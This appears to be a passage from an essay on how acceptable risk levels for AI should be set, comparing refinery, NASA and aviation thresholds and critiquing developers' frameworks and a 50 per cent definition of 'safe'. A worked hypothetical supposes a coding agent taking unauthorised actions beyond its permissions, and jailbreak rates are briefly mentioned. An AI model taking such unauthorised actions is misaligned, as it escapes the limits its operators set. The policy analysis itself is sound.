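Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies shouldn't set the safety target. They draw on Chauncey Starr, the engineer who compared voluntary and involuntary risks. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and society should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have taken over that decision and used talk of an arms race to justify weaker standards. They want AI in weapons and critical infrastructure to meet the thresholds that already apply to other safety-critical systems.

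This argument is most convincing where AI becomes part of a system that already has a limit. If a chemical plant is allowed at most one explosion in 50,000 years, replacing a valve controller with an AI model is no reason to allow more. The argument is less helpful for a general-purpose chatbot, which has no obvious predecessor. Existing thresholds also did not all come from democratic debate. As the section on safety goals described, aviation regulators got their limit of one in a billion from a rough calculation, although they answered to a government and did not sell the aircraft.

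Bloomfield and Rushby agree that how much risk is tolerable is a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They report that people have judged deaths caused by autonomous vehicles to be 100 times less tolerable than those caused by human drivers. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good objection to using the average alone, since copies of one agent, like robotaxis in a fleet, can all fail at once. But the comparison still matters to a buyer if the alternative is a human who makes more mistakes.

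Some frameworks instead tie the level to what competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Stelling and colleagues found a related clause in Anthropic's 2025 policy, on the grounds that the extra risk from its own model would be small. Even if each release adds little risk, the total can become large. If ten developers each add a tenth of the existing risk, together they double it without any of them breaking its own rule.

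*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes its risk limits from other industries. MIRI is an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, and the essay's author used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. The essay estimates that a well-run refinery accepts a yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a single source of danger will kill someone. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded 3 in a million. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

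The essay concedes that these figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey covers the whole field over an unlimited period, not one project in one year, and the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI. We can adjust for the difference in scope and period. If we spread a total risk of 5 per cent evenly over ten projects and 50 years, each project has a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the same as the refinery. But the refinery's figure is for one death, while the project puts eight billion people at risk, so its expected harm is 800,000 deaths a year. The unit of exposure therefore can't account for the difference.

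A better objection is that the survey figure is only opinion. Compton's colleagues could calculate the chance of igniting the atmosphere from known physics, while nobody can do that for AI. The essay answers that mature industries don't start an operation if they can't show that it is safe enough. This is a stronger argument because it depends on how confident we must be that the risk is acceptable, rather than on what level of risk is acceptable. It still leaves out what people would lose by waiting, which could be a great deal if AI cured diseases. NASA's figure is also a poor guide to the acceptable level of a risk to everyone, because astronauts consent to the risk of a launch.

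At the other extreme, some alignment researchers, following Yudkowsky, call an artificial general intelligence (AGI) "safe" if deploying it has no more than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. At that limit, expected deaths would be at least 500 million. They use this target, though they don't consider it a good outcome, because they believe current methods would make disaster almost certain. In their view, getting the chance down to 50 per cent with an AGI powerful enough to be useful would be most of the work, and reducing it further should then be fairly easy. They compare this to a randomised circuit that gives the right answer 51 per cent of the time, which engineers can make much more reliable.

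The circuit improves because engineers can run it repeatedly and take the majority answer. About 6,800 independent runs would raise the chance of a correct answer from 51 to 95 per cent. Nobody can repeat a deployment that might kill a billion people, and copies of the same AGI would probably fail together. The researchers could reply that they only expect the same understanding to solve both problems. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the comparison with circuits. Their definition is useful as a research milestone but would be disastrous as a safety target, and a reader who saw the word "safe" without the definition couldn't tell which of the two it meant.

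### Whether a false number is worse than none

Stelling and colleagues quote reasons that developers have given for not setting numerical limits. Meta hopes that research will improve how risks are quantified. Cohere leaves out some dangers because the methods for studying them are immature. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and attaches no acceptance criteria to them.

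They are right that nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe well, but a company can set a target without that measurement. The coding company can decide that it will accept one unauthorised action per ten million sessions before it knows how to check. Aviation regulators kept a limit for software even though no test could confirm that the software met it, and they used the limit to decide how strictly engineers had to work. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company that states no tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders find it harder to notice if the company loosens it.

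Developers also omit more modest numbers, even though the science is mature enough to support them. A developer could support a claim that its jailbreak rate is below 1 per cent with about 300 attempts that all fail, if it specified the attackers and their budget. The law may partly explain the omission. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, and a violation is easier to prove when the framework states a number than when it uses a phrase such as "appropriate safeguards".

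A false estimate can still do damage. Suppose the coding company believes that its agent takes one unauthorised action a year, while the true number is 1,000. The company would calculate that the $10,000 cap saves about $100,000 a year. If the cap costs $200,000 a year in lost productivity, the company will remove it, and the expected loss will rise from about $1.1 million to $101 million. A company with no estimate might have kept the cap out of caution.

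The mistake was to treat a guess as a measurement. If the engineers had reported a range of one to 1,000 actions a year, and the number of sessions it was based on, the company would have seen that the cap might save between $100,000 and $100 million. It would then have had good reason to keep the cap until the tests narrowed the range.
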